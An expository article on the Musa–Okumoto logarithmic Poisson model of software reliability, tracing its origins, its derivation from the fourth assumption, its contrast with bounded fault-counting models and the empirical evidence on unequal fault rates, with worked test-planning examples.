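# The Musa–Okumoto logarithmic Poisson model of software failures

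## Failures, faults and running time

The Musa–Okumoto logarithmic Poisson model is a formula for how often a computer program fails while its developers test and repair it. John Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, published it in 1984 in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*. Each further expected failure lowers the failure rate by the same proportion, and the expected number of failures grows with the logarithm of running time, without limit. Engineers use formulas of this kind to decide whether to stop testing a program that still fails, though less often than at first.

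*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) points out that any program of real size accepts far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test. A single bit out of thousands may separate a combination that works from one that does not. Testing one input therefore tells a tester much less about similar inputs than loading a bridge with ten tonnes tells an engineer about whether it can hold nine.

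In 1973, Musa was a software manager at Bell Laboratories, where he and his testers were under pressure to deliver more reliable programs sooner and for less money, as he recalled in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article for the website StickyMinds. He had spent about fifteen years on the Nike-Zeus anti-missile project. In a 2006 interview, which appears in Cusick (2019), *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, he said the practice of the time was "basically guessing when the software would be ready". According to the University of Memphis' profile *Kazu Okumoto*, Okumoto worked on software reliability for his doctorate at Syracuse University, partly funded by the US Air Force. He then taught at Rutgers and joined Bell Laboratories in 1980, where he and Musa began to work together.

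Musa and Ackerman proposed replacing the guess with a statistical claim. For example, a team might state, with a given degree of confidence, that a program has at least a 0.995 probability of running for 1,000 processor hours without failure under specified conditions of use. This claim is much weaker than "the program is correct", but a team can check it if everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, an hour and a condition of use.

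### Failures and faults

A failure occurs when a running program departs from its users' requirements. Musa and Ackerman divide a program's work into runs, each of which turns inputs into outputs and uses processor time. If the outputs do not meet the requirements, one or more failures have occurred. A correct output that arrives too late is also a failure if the requirements set a time limit.

A fault is the defect in the program that causes failures and that a repair removes. One fault can cause hundreds of failures, or it can sit in the program for years and cause none because nobody supplies the inputs that trigger it. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, calls the inputs on which a given fault produces a failure its "fail set". Running the faulty instructions produces a failure only if the data also have certain values at that moment. The number of failures a fault causes therefore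 depends on how large its fail set is and how often users supply inputs in it.

A fault may cause the same failure again before anyone fixes it. Musa and Ackerman do not count these repeats. This brings the number of failures close to the number of faults discovered, but the two can differ because a repair may miss the fault or introduce a new one.

A bare count of failures also gives a misaligned column in a report the same weight as a crash. Testers can sort failures by severity. Lyu's example classes are catastrophic, major and minor, and their definitions vary from system to system. Conclusions about safety require this sorting, or something like it, because a curve fitted to all failures together gives no separate estimate for the catastrophic ones.

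### Conditions of use, and why Musa counted processor time

The operational profile of a program is the kinds of input it receives in use, with their relative frequencies. In an example from Musa's StickyMinds article, adapted from an AT&T call-forwarding service, fax-call handling received 85 of 500 test cases, or 17 percent, in line with the profile. Projects were already using operational profiles when Musa first described the idea in full in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). The profile matters because a reliability figure holds only for the pattern of use under which it was measured. If customers start to send far more faxes, the program may fail more often even though its code has not changed.

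Early models measured time in days and did not carry over well from one project to the next. According to Lyu, Martin Shooman tied a key parameter of his model to changes in staffing over a project, and had to choose a different mathematical form for different projects. Norman Schneidewind also found that the best-fitting distribution changed from project to project. Musa suspected that the use of calendar time was the problem. A team may run the program for ten hours one day and leave the machine idle the next, when the program cannot fail, but a count of days treats the two alike. In *Software Reliability Modeling*, a workshop paper from about 1979, Musa argued that the stress that brings out failures depends on processor time, not calendar time.

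Execution time, written τ, is the processor time for which the program has run. Musa introduced it to the field in *A theory of software reliability and its application* (1975), which describes a method for estimating how much execution time a team would need to reach a reliability goal. The method then converts this estimate into the dates managers want. Lyu cites three studies in favour of execution time, including Musa and Okumoto's own *A comparison of time domains for software reliability models* (1984). When teams cannot measure processor time, they often count transactions or commands instead.

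Processor hours still vary in how heavily they exercise a program. A faster machine does more work in an hour, and a tester trying to break a program strains it more than a customer does. Musa and Ackerman report a case from Hewlett-Packard, where H. Dean Drake and Duane Wolting studied the built-in software of two computer terminals. After 647 hours of testing the first terminal, their fitted curve gave a rate of 0.294 failures per test hour. Customers had such terminals switched on for about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so this rate is equivalent to 0.067 failures per calendar hour. The rate that Drake and Wolting estimated from field data was lower still, by a factor of nearly 48,000. They applied the same factor to the second terminal and predicted 1.41 failures a year per hundred terminals. The observed figure was 1.58.

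The prediction was good, but it depended mostly on the correction factor taken from the earlier product and little on the curve. Field failures were also dated by their repairs, so a failure that a customer put up with would not have been counted.

### Random failures at a changing rate

Models of software failures use probability because people cannot tell in advance where programmers have left faults or which input will come next. A program does the same thing every time it starts from the same state with the same input, and Schneidewind recalled in an interview with Cusick that many experts in the early 1970s objected to using probability for this reason. He replied that someone who knew everything about a program and its inputs would not need probability, but nobody has that knowledge.

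The usual description of such failures is a Poisson process, which also serves for telephone calls reaching a switchboard. Events occur at random and independently of one another, at some average rate. For software under repair the rate has to fall as time goes on, and a process whose rate changes with time is a non-homogeneous Poisson process. One function specifies it completely. This is μ(τ), the expected failures, meaning the average number of failures that the model predicts by execution time τ. Its slope is the failure intensity,

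λ(τ) = dμ/dτ,

the expected failures per unit of execution time at the moment τ. When μ(τ) is a straight line the intensity is constant, which suits a program that nobody is repairing. Under repair the curve of μ(τ) should bend over and flatten as λ(τ) drops.

The chance of a quiet period follows in two steps. Between τ and τ + x the model predicts m = μ(τ + x) − μ(τ) failures on average. In a Poisson process, the probability of exactly k failures in that period is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!. Put k = 0, and both mᵏ and k! equal 1, which leaves

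R(x | τ) = exp(−[μ(τ + x) − μ(τ)]).

This is the program's reliability, the probability that it runs for a further period x without failing, given that it has already run for τ. Reliability can't increase with x, but it should increase with τ when that time is spent on testing and repair.

Much of this assumes that failures are independent, which may not hold in real programs. One input may regularly follow another, and one fault may prevent the program from reaching code that contains others. Lyu treats both as minor effects during system testing, and cites a 1979 study by Musa of failure records from 15 projects, which found no significant correlation. This is reasonably good evidence for those projects, but the result may not apply to other kinds of software.

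For a given μ(τ), the forecast depends on the running time and not on how many failures have occurred. Two programs with the same μ(τ) and the same running time get the same forecast, even if one has failed thirty times and the other twenty. In practice the failure count still affects the forecast, because engineers use it to estimate μ(τ).

A small table that Lyu gives as typical failure data can illustrate the formula. It records 24 failures over 72 hours, with 11 in the first 24 hours, 10 in the second and 3 in the third. If the hours are taken as execution time, the formula gives the probability that the next 8 hours will pass without a failure. The average over the whole record is one failure every 3 hours, so the expected number in 8 hours is 2.67 and the probability is exp(−2.67), about 0.07. But failures became less frequent, averaging one every 8 hours, or 0.125 per hour, over the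 last 24 hours. If the intensity stays at that level, the expected number for the next 8 hours is 1 and the probability is exp(−1), about 0.37.

For a clean run of 24 hours the chance is exp(−3), or 0.05. To raise it to 0.95 the team would have to bring the intensity down to about 0.002 failures per hour, roughly a sixtieth of its present value. (And the present value comes from three failures, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.)

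### Growth models, with and without a ceiling

The example assumed that the failure intensity would stay constant. It should fall if the team keeps repairing faults, but the 72 hours of data are not enough to determine how fast. Estimating that requires an assumption about the shape of the intensity curve. A reliability growth model is such an assumption, written as a formula for how failures become rarer as people test and repair a program.

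Musa and Ackerman describe how a team would use a reliability model. The testers draw their test cases in proportion to the operational profile, record the execution time between failures, and fit the model's curve to the record. They keep testing until the fitted curve shows, with the confidence they require, that the failure intensity has dropped to a level agreed beforehand, called the failure-intensity objective. The choice of objective depends partly on cost, because a lower one requires more spending on testing before release but reduces the cost of failures afterwards.

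In a bounded model, μ(τ) approaches a ceiling, so the expected total number of failures is finite however long the program runs. In an unbounded model, μ(τ) grows without limit, though it may grow more and more slowly.

Musa and Ackerman's illustration uses Musa's earlier model, which is bounded and in which every repair lowers the failure intensity by the same amount. They fitted it to 98 failures in about 11 processor hours of testing. The estimated total was 105 failures, with an upper limit of 115 at 95 percent confidence, which left about 7 still to come. A manager would understandably want that number, but the logarithmic model cannot provide it because its expected number of failures has no upper limit. The central question about the model is therefore whether anyone can ever call the system safe.

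As the further period x grows without limit, the reliability formula gives the chance that the program never fails again. In the bounded model, with 7 expected failures left, that chance is exp(−7), a little under one in a thousand. If the expected number of failures is unbounded, the chance is exactly zero, no matter how long the team has tested. The ceiling therefore changes the probability, but in this example it is close to zero either way.

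The probability of running without failure from τ to τ + x depends only on the increase in μ over that period, not on the total number of failures expected over unlimited time. If the increase is 0.01, the probability is 99 percent, whether the model's total is finite or unbounded. A program with an unbounded expected total can therefore be very reliable over a year of use, or over the whole service life of a machine. It is harder to say whether a team can justify claiming such reliability, because the fitted curve would have to hold at failure intensities far lower than any the team has observed. Reliability also describes only how often the program fails, and a system that fails once in ten years may still be unsafe if that failure kills someone.

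## 1972–1983: equal repairs, and evidence that faults are unequal

Musa and Ackerman's estimate of 7 failures still to come depended on the assumption that every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda of McDonnell Douglas Astronautics had made that assumption in 1972, in a model they developed for a US Navy data system and parts of the Apollo software.

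Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, lists what they assumed. A program starts with N faults, each equally likely to cause a failure and independent of the others. When a fault causes a failure, the programmers remove it at once and add no new one. The failure rate at any moment is then proportional to the number of faults left. By the time of the i-th failure they have removed i − 1 faults, so the rate before that failure is

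φ[N − (i − 1)],

where φ is the rate that each fault contributes. The rate is constant between failures and drops by φ at each repair. Its graph is a staircase with equal steps, and it reaches zero after N repairs. Farr also shows that Shooman's model, from the same year, is equivalent to this one.

Musa's 1975 model kept the staircase but measured time as execution time instead of calendar time. *Software Reliability Modeling* explains that it also used a fault reduction factor, the ratio of net faults removed to failures, to allow for repairs that miss a fault or introduce another. If the factor is 0.9, ten failures remove nine faults on average, and a program with 90 faults should fail 100 times before none are left. Musa hoped to predict the starting failure rate before testing began, from the program's size and speed and an estimate of how many faults programmers leave per line. Littlewood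 and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, thought these refinements made the model attractive to users, but argued that its validity still depended on the Jelinski–Moranda assumptions.

In 1979 Amrit Goel and Okumoto replaced the staircase with a smooth curve. Their model is a non-homogeneous Poisson process in which the failure intensity falls in proportion to the expected number of failures so far. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, shows that all three models have the same equations for expected failures and failure intensity. The models differ in what N means. A Jelinski–Moranda program with N = 100 fails exactly 100 times if it runs for long enough. In the Goel–Okumoto model 100 is only the average, and a program could easily end up failing 90 or 110 times.

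### The basic model

Let λ0 be the failure intensity when observation begins and ν0 the ceiling on expected failures. The assumption of equal repairs is then

λ = λ0(1 − μ/ν0).

At the start, μ is 0 and the intensity is λ0. Each expected failure lowers the intensity by the same amount, λ0/ν0, so it reaches 0 when μ reaches ν0.

To find how μ depends on execution time, write r = ν0 − μ for the expected failures still to come. Since μ grows at the rate λ, r shrinks at that rate. The assumption can also be written λ = (λ0/ν0)r, so

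dr/dτ = −(λ0/ν0)r.

A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially. As r starts at ν0, it equals ν0e^(−λ0τ/ν0) at time τ, and subtracting this from ν0 gives

μ(τ) = ν0(1 − e^(−λ0τ/ν0)).

The slope of this curve is λ(τ) = λ0e^(−λ0τ/ν0).

The same curve follows if each fault causes failures at the same rate φ. The chance that a fault has caused no failures by time τ is then e^(−φτ). With N such faults, the expected number found by time τ is N(1 − e^(−φτ)), which is the formula above with N = ν0 and φ = λ0/ν0.

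For example, a program might start with 10 failures per CPU hour and have a ceiling of 100 failures. Each expected failure then lowers the intensity by 0.1 per hour. After 10 hours, μ is 100(1 − e⁻¹), or about 63 failures, and the intensity has dropped to 3.7 per hour. After 100 hours, the exponent is −10, μ is 99.995 failures, and the intensity is 0.00045 per hour, or one failure in 2,200 hours.

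Each tenfold reduction in failure intensity takes the same additional running time, in this case 23 hours. After 100 hours the expected number of remaining failures is only 0.0045, so the probability that the program never fails again is exp(−0.0045), or 99.5 percent. If the assumption of equal repairs were right, about four days of processor time would be enough to declare this program almost certainly free of faults.

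### Estimates of perfection

In practice engineers have to estimate ν0 from the failures they have seen. They usually use maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed record most probable. Littlewood and Sofer applied it to the Jelinski–Moranda model, using failure records that Musa had collected. From the 25th failure onwards in the record called System 3, the best estimate of N equalled the number of faults already found. The fitted model therefore implied that no faults remained, but the program failed again. The same thing happened in System 40 between the 76th failure and the 99th. In System 5, the estimate of N was infinite for the first 150 failures because the record showed no improvement.

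In almost every record that Littlewood and Sofer analysed, the model predicted better reliability than the software later showed. Failure data could also leave estimates very uncertain, as in a sample printout in *Software Reliability Modeling*. After 136 failures, Musa's program estimated the current mean time to failure at 20.4 hours. At the optimistic end of the 95 percent confidence range, it printed 999999 hours and a total of 136 failures, so the data were consistent with no faults remaining.

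In this model the failure rate falls in a straight line as repairs accumulate, and the ceiling, N, is the point where the line meets the horizontal axis. Testers have data only from the left of the graph, so a small error in the slope can move that point a long way, which makes the estimates unstable. Ernest Forman and Nozer Singpurwalla had found that the estimate of N could be trusted only when almost all the faults were gone. Littlewood and Sofer remark that this doesn't help people who cannot tell when that is.

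Some of the optimism in these forecasts came from the fitting method, so they do not prove that repairs are unequal. Littlewood and Sofer kept the equal steps but replaced the single best estimate with a range of plausible values, weighted by how well each agreed with the record. This gave better predictions on all the records they used for the comparison. But they also doubted that the steps were equal, since even a programmer who is sure that a repair worked does not know how much effect it had: "have we eliminated a large fault or a small one?"

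### Why the first repairs should matter most

Littlewood, a mathematician at City University in London, had been making this case for some years. Littlewood (1980), in *Theories of Software Reliability*, judged the assumptions of the early fault-counting models deficient. Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, disputed the idea that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate, and proposed a model in which early repairs reduce that rate more than later ones. A fault that users meet often is likely to appear early, so programmers tend to remove the worst faults first. Most of the remaining faults hardly ever cause trouble, so removing one of them changes little.

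Suppose fault i causes failures at the rate φᵢ, and all N faults together cause them at the rate λ. The chance that fault i causes the first failure is φᵢ/λ, and repairing it lowers the rate by φᵢ, so the average drop at the first repair is the sum of φᵢ²/λ over all the faults. This equals λ/N, the step in the Jelinski–Moranda staircase, when the faults are equal, and is always larger when they are unequal.

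Suppose the program in the earlier example still has 100 faults and starts at 10 failures per hour, but ten of the faults cause 9.9 of those failures and the other ninety together cause the remaining 0.1. The first repair now lowers the rate by 0.98 on average, compared with 0.1 when the faults were equal. After 10 hours the testers should have found about 11 faults, compared with 63 in the equal-fault model. After 100 hours they should have found 19 or 20, and the intensity should be 0.09 per hour, or about one failure every 11 hours, compared with one every 2,200 hours in the equal-fault model.

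If each fault is removed when it first causes a failure, this program can still produce only 100 failures, and it would eventually reach that number. Unequal faults are therefore evidence against equal steps, but they are consistent with a finite total. They do make the total much less useful, because the last faults may take far longer to appear than anyone will spend on testing.

Moranda had already published a model with shrinking steps in 1975. In his geometric model, each failure multiplies the rate by a constant k less than 1. If the rate starts at D, it is Dk after the first failure, Dk² after the second, and so on. With D = 10 and k = 0.99, the first repair lowers the rate from 10 to 9.9, as in the equal-step example. After ten repairs the rates are still close, at 9.04 in the geometric model and 9.0 in the equal-step model, but after ninety they are 4.0 and 1.0. The hundredth repair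 brings the equal-step rate to zero, while the geometric rate is 3.7 and never reaches zero.

The geometric model therefore sets no limit on the total number of failures. The logarithmic model of 1984 also makes the failure rate fall by a constant proportion, but per expected failure instead of per actual one. A team with a dozen recorded failures would have had little chance of telling whether the rate was falling by a constant proportion or by a constant amount at each failure.

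### Putting the faults back

An ordinary test record cannot show directly how unequal faults are. Programmers repair a fault after its first failure, so the record has only one waiting time for each fault, which is too little to estimate its failure rate accurately. Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan of Boeing, working under a NASA contract, avoided this problem by putting the faults back and starting the test again.

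In Nagel and Skrivan's first study, two programmers each wrote a program for each of three problems, making six programs. The experimenters ran each program on random inputs and compared its output with that of an older program that had been in use for some time. When the outputs disagreed, they recorded which fault was responsible and how many inputs the program had processed since the last failure. They then corrected the fault and continued until a stopping rule ended the run. They restored the original faults and repeated the process with new random inputs, 50 times for each program. Nagel and Skrivan (1982) reported in *Software reliability* that the wide variation in fault rates "invalidates many of the popular software reliability models now in use".

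A second study, Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan's *Software Reliability* (1984), added six programs and three programmers, and gives the estimated probability of failure per execution for every fault found. One program performed satellite calculations from three positions on the Earth and an angle. Its programmer had more than 20 years' experience, and it contained at least 15 faults. One fault gave a compass bearing the wrong sign and caused a failure in 47 percent of executions. Another produced a wrong answer when all three positions had the same longitude, about once in 250,000 executions. The most frequent fault was more than 100,000 times as likely to cause a failure as the rarest.

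The table shows how this program's failure probability fell as the experimenters repaired it. The last column gives the probabilities that equal steps would have produced if the program had contained only the 15 faults found.

| Faults repaired | Observed probability of failure per execution | Probability with 15 equal faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.61 |
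| 3 | 0.025 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.00033 | 0.38 |

After seven repairs, the equal-step model's prediction is more than a thousand times too high. Any faults the experimenters missed would make the equal steps smaller and the mismatch worse. The error here is pessimistic because the starting probability is known and the number of faults is fixed. When engineers instead fit the model to a failure record, they choose the ceiling to match the rapid early improvement, which can make later forecasts too optimistic.

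A constant proportion fits much better. On average, each of the seven repairs cut the failure probability to about a third of its previous value. Nagel and colleagues describe the logarithm of the failure rate as nearly linear in the number of repairs, which is the pattern of Moranda's geometric model. But single repairs in this program left anywhere from a tenth to six tenths of the previous probability. In another program, the first repair cut it from 0.27 to 0.03, and the next three together reduced it only to 0.012. The data are much stronger evidence against equal steps than for equal proportions.

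The experiments gave more support to Jelinski and Moranda's assumption that the waiting times between failures follow an exponential distribution. The observed times came close to it, except for the very longest and shortest. The experiments also gave a small example of how the operational profile affects which faults appear. When the experimenters reran one of the original programs with more inputs near the equator, one of its known faults did not appear in any of the 50 runs.

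All these programs were small and each had a single author, so a telephone exchange may not behave the same way. But the main finding held up when others tested it. Janet Dunham and John Pierce repeated the work, as The Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) recounts, and Dunham later repeated it with a colleague named Lauterbach. *An experiment in software reliability*, which used radar-tracking programs, again found that fault rates differed significantly and that the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line.

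### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published evidence from large commercial software. He had examined several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products, including the MVS operating system and the IMS database system, and traced each failure to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990) reprint his figures in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*. The figures group the faults by how long a single user would run the product, on average, before encountering each one.

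The rarest class held 33.4 percent of the faults, each of which a user would meet once in 5,000 years. Another 28.2 percent were in the next class, with a rate of once in 1,580 years. At the other end, 0.4 percent of the faults would each affect a user about every 19 months. The proportions hardly varied across the nine products, and the rarest class held between 31 and 34 percent of the faults in each.

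IBM could learn about such rare faults because it had many customers. If 5,000 customers run a product, a fault that each would encounter once in 5,000 years will appear at one of them about once a year. Even rarer faults would mostly have gone unreported, so the true spread is probably wider than the one Adams found.

Cobb and Mills multiply the share of faults in each class by their failure rate to get the share of failures that class causes. They find that the two classes whose faults cause failures least often account for 61.6 percent of the repairs but only 2.9 percent of the failures a typical user would see. The two whose faults cause failures most often account for 1.4 percent of the repairs and 53.7 percent of the failures. If faults were equal, programmers would have to repair half of them to halve the failure rate. In these products, they could have done it by repairing only the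 faults in those last two classes, about one in seventy of the total.

A count of remaining faults is therefore a poor guide to how often a program will fail. A product could still contain more than half its original faults but fail at only a small fraction of its original rate. Removing the rest might not improve it. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to repair something else. They had a reason to stress this, since they were promoting a development method that avoids ordinary debugging, but Adams also took the harm from faulty repairs into account. He advised the typical customer to install repairs for most late-found faults only once those faults caused trouble.

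## 1984: the assumption, the derivation and a worked example

Musa and Okumoto presented the logarithmic model in March 1984, at the Seventh International Conference on Software Engineering in Orlando, Florida. In Musa's basic model, every expected failure reduces the failure intensity by the same amount. In the logarithmic model, the reduction is ten times as large when the program fails ten times an hour as when it fails once an hour.

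### What Musa and Okumoto assumed

The mathematics needs four assumptions:

1. No failures have occurred at τ = 0, when observation begins.
2. The numbers of failures in separate stretches of execution time are independent of one another.
3. In a very short time Δτ the chance of one failure is λ(τ)Δτ, and the chance of two or more is negligible.
4. The failure intensity falls exponentially as expected failures accumulate: λ = λ0e^(−θμ).

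The Goel–Okumoto model shares assumptions 1 to 3, which define a non-homogeneous Poisson process. Only the fourth assumption is specific to the logarithmic model. In that assumption, λ0 is the initial failure intensity and θ is the decay parameter. Each additional expected failure multiplies the intensity by e^(−θ), whatever its current value.

Musa and Ackerman also require that the operational profile stay the same throughout testing and that programmers try to repair the fault behind each new failure, though the repair may come late or go wrong. The assumptions do not include the number of faults in the program, so nobody has to estimate it.

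Because the model allows for late and faulty repairs, it could be used where others could not. Stanko (1991), in *A Standardized Software Reliability Measurement Methodology*, looked for a model for the US Air Force's operational tests of new weapon systems. In these tests, programmers might not repair a fault right after the flight that exposed it, and the repair might not work. Stanko rejected the Jelinski–Moranda model and several others, partly because they require immediate and perfect repairs. He kept Musa's basic model and the logarithmic one.

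Musa and Ackerman consider the fourth assumption particularly suitable when the operational profile is highly uneven. Suppose a program has four operations that receive 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1 percent of the inputs. Each operation contains ten faults, and each fault causes the same small share of its operation's runs to fail. Testers will find the faults in the busiest operation first, and repairing those ten cuts the failure intensity to a tenth of its starting value. The next ten repairs cut it to a hundredth, and the ten after that to a thousandth. Uneven use alone therefore makes the intensity fall by a constant proportion for every ten repairs.

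The size of each fault's fail set also matters, so an uneven profile is not enough by itself. If fail sets were larger where use was lighter, the two effects would cancel and the basic model would be right, but there is no obvious reason to expect this. An uneven profile isn't necessary either, since Nagel and Skrivan found very unequal faults in programs run on random inputs. The imaginary program also has only forty faults, so its decline ends at the fortieth repair, while the decline in Musa and Okumoto's formula never ends.

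### From the assumption to the curve

Failure intensity is the slope of the curve of expected failures, so the fourth assumption is an equation for that curve:

dμ/dτ = λ0e^(−θμ).

Multiplying both sides by e^(θμ) gives

e^(θμ) · dμ/dτ = λ0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the quantity e^(θμ)/θ grows with execution time. That quantity therefore grows at the constant rate λ0. It starts at 1/θ, because μ is 0 when observation begins, and so

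e^(θμ)/θ = 1/θ + λ0τ.

Multiplying by θ turns this into e^(θμ) = 1 + λ0θτ. Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives the formula from which the model takes its name:

μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ0θτ).

For the intensity, put 1 + λ0θτ in place of e^(θμ) in the original assumption:

λ(τ) = λ0/(1 + λ0θτ).

This is easier to picture upside down:

1/λ = 1/λ0 + θτ.

The left-hand side is roughly the average time between failures at the current intensity. It grows by θ hours for every hour of running. After a long test, the starting value 1/λ0 hardly matters, and the time between failures is close to θτ. With θ = 0.02, a program needs about 5,000 hours of testing to reach about 100 hours between failures, whatever its initial failure intensity.

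The intensity tends to zero, because the denominator 1 + λ0θτ grows for ever. The expected number of failures has no limit, though. To find when it reaches any chosen number M, solve the formula for τ:

τ = (e^(θM) − 1)/(λ0θ).

The expected number of failures reaches any value M in a finite time, so it has no upper limit. It keeps growing even as the failure intensity falls toward zero, because the intensity eventually halves only when the running time doubles. Each doubling then lasts twice as long as the one before at half the intensity, so it adds about the same number of failures, (1/θ) ln 2. In the basic model, the intensity halves at fixed intervals, so each interval adds half as many failures as the one before and the total is finite.

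The failure rate's limit of zero is an assumption about repairs. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, lists a variant of Moranda's geometric model that adds a constant c to the failure rate, so the rate levels off at c however many faults the programmers repair. A team that introduced new faults as fast as it removed old ones might see a similar levelling off, and the logarithmic curve would then predict too few failures.

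### Ten failures an hour

This example starts at 10 failures per CPU hour, as the basic example did, with θ equal to 0.02. Each expected failure multiplies the intensity by e^(−0.02), about 0.98, so about 35 expected failures halve it. Since λ0θ is 0.2, the formulas become μ = 50 ln(1 + 0.2τ) and λ = 10/(1 + 0.2τ). In the table, the basic model again has a ceiling of 100 failures.

| CPU hours | Expected failures, logarithmic | Failures per hour, logarithmic | Expected failures, basic | Failures per hour, basic |
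|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.3 | 10 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 55 | 3.3 | 63 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 152 | 0.48 | 100 | 0.00045 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 0.050 | 100 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 380 | 0.0050 | 100 | practically 0 |

The logarithmic intensity falls faster at first. The first expected failure lowers it by about 0.2 failures per hour, compared with 0.1 in the basic model, so the logarithmic model predicts fewer failures by 10 hours, 55 rather than 63. But chance could easily produce a gap that large, since a Poisson count with either average typically differs from that average by 7 or 8. A team comparing the models after 10 hours would have little reason to prefer one to the other.

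At 100 hours, the program still fails about every 2 hours in the logarithmic model, but only about every 2,200 hours in the basic model. A manager who fitted the basic model might therefore release the program, while one who fitted the logarithmic model to the same early record might order months more testing.

Expected failures have no upper limit, but they eventually grow very slowly. They reach 500 after about 110,000 hours, or twelve and a half years on one processor, and 1,000 after about 277,000 years. At that point, the lack of a limit makes no practical difference for a single machine.

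It can matter to the supplier of a popular product. A hundred thousand copies running day and night would accumulate 277,000 years of execution time in less than three years. If every copy received every repair, the supplier could expect the thousandth failure within that time. By then the intensity would be so low that a single user would meet a new failure about once in 5,500 years, close to the rate of the rarest faults Adams recorded at IBM. The supplier would still hear of one about every three weeks.

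### Expected failures and actual failures

In the fourth assumption, μ is the expected number of failures, not the number testers have recorded. The two are easy to confuse. Even Stanko describes the formula λ = λ0e^(−θμ) as giving the intensity from the failures "actually" experienced, and engineers often use it that way.

Moranda's geometric model uses the actual number of failures, so its rate falls in a step at each failure. Tian describes it as closely related to the logarithmic model, and on average the two are almost the same. If the rate starts at 10 per hour and each failure multiplies it by e^(−0.02), the hundredth failure arrives after 31.6 hours on average. In the logarithmic model, the expected count reaches 100 after 31.9 hours.

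The two models predict different amounts of variation in failure counts. Suppose that many teams each test a copy of the program in the example for 100 hours. In the logarithmic model, their failure counts average 152, with a standard deviation of about 12, the square root of the average, as in any Poisson process. In the staircase model, the average is about the same but the standard deviation is only about 5. This is because a team that has had more failures than usual has taken more steps down, so its later failures come more slowly, while a team that has had few is still on a higher step. In the logarithmic model, the number of failures a team has already had doesn't affect how quickly later ones come.

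The forecasts differ for the same reason. If one team has recorded 140 failures after 100 hours and another has recorded 165, the staircase model predicts 0.61 failures per hour for the first team's program and 0.37 for the second's. With λ0 and θ already fixed, the logarithmic model predicts 0.48 for both.

The intensity is supposed to fall because programmers repair faults, but in the logarithmic model a single failure and its repair have no immediate effect on it. Instead, the intensity falls with running time, at a pace that reflects the average effect of many repairs. *Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?* (2022), a Hiroshima University comparison of bounded and unbounded models, connects unbounded models of this kind with "minimal repair", a term from machine maintenance for a repair that leaves a machine just as likely to fail as it was just before it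 broke down.

Musa and Okumoto kept the model simple by using the expected number of failures instead of the actual count. The intensity therefore depends only on execution time, and every forecast follows from a single curve. Using the actual count would have made the intensity itself random, and there would have been no equally short formula for the chance of a week without failures.

### Planning a test

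A manager usually wants to know how many more failures the team will have to deal with before it reaches its failure-intensity objective, and how long that will take. Let λ1 be the present intensity and λ2 the objective. By the fourth assumption, Δμ further expected failures multiply the intensity by e^(−θΔμ), so λ2/λ1 = e^(−θΔμ). Taking logarithms gives

Δμ = (1/θ) ln(λ1/λ2).

The extra running time follows from the straight line for 1/λ, which rises by θ for every hour:

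Δτ = (1/θ)(1/λ2 − 1/λ1).

Neither formula contains λ0, so the manager needs only the present intensity, the objective and θ. According to Stanko, only the basic and logarithmic models, of those he compared, had straightforward equations for both quantities. For the basic model, the quantities are (ν0/λ0)(λ1 − λ2) failures and (ν0/λ0) ln(λ1/λ2) hours.

Here are the results for the two examples, in which θ is 0.02 and ν0/λ0 is 10 hours.

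| Change in failures per hour | Extra failures, logarithmic | Extra hours, logarithmic | Extra failures, basic | Extra hours, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.1 | 115 | 450 | 9 | 23 |
| From 0.1 to 0.01 | 115 | 4,500 | 0.9 | 23 |

In the logarithmic model, each tenfold improvement takes as many repairs as the previous one but ten times as much running time. In the basic model, each takes the same running time as the previous one and a tenth as many repairs. A manager who believed the basic model would see no reason not to ask for another tenfold improvement, since it would take only one more day of processor time.

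Stanko's table of targets shows how much the two models' predictions can differ. He supposes that a weapon system runs for 500 hours a year and that its software does not change between releases, so its failure intensity stays where it was when testing ended. For a 99 percent chance of a year without failure, the intensity λ must satisfy exp(−500λ) = 0.99, which gives about 0.00002 failures per hour. If testing has already reduced the intensity to 0.01 per hour, then with the parameters used here the basic model requires another 62 hours of testing and the logarithmic model about 2.5 million hours, or 283 years on one processor.

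Testers can shorten the work somewhat through what Musa and Ackerman call "testing compression", which means choosing test cases to avoid repeating runs that are unlikely to reveal anything new. In their sample project, an hour of such testing was worth two hours of ordinary use, so the expected failure intensity in operation was half that measured in the test. Halving the test time would still leave more than a million hours in Stanko's case. Targets this low are hard to support with evidence under any model.

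Musa and Ackerman suggest choosing the objective that minimises the total cost of testing and of failures after release. In the logarithmic model this has a short answer if programmers make no repairs after release. Suppose that an hour of testing costs c, a failure in use costs K, and all the copies together will run for L hours. Reaching the objective λ2 from a much higher intensity costs about c/(θλ2), and the failures in use cost KLλ2. One cost falls and the other rises as λ2 increases, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

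λ2 = √(c/(θKL)).

With testing at $200 an hour, failures at $1,000 each and a million hours of use, the best objective is about 0.003 failures per hour. The team would test for nearly 16,000 hours, and users would encounter about 3,200 failures. If each failure cost a hundred times as much, the best objective would be only ten times lower, and users would still encounter about 320. That may be a sensible trade-off for a word processor, but it would be hard to defend for a system whose failures injure people. The calculation accounts for injuries only if someone has included them in the cost of a failure.

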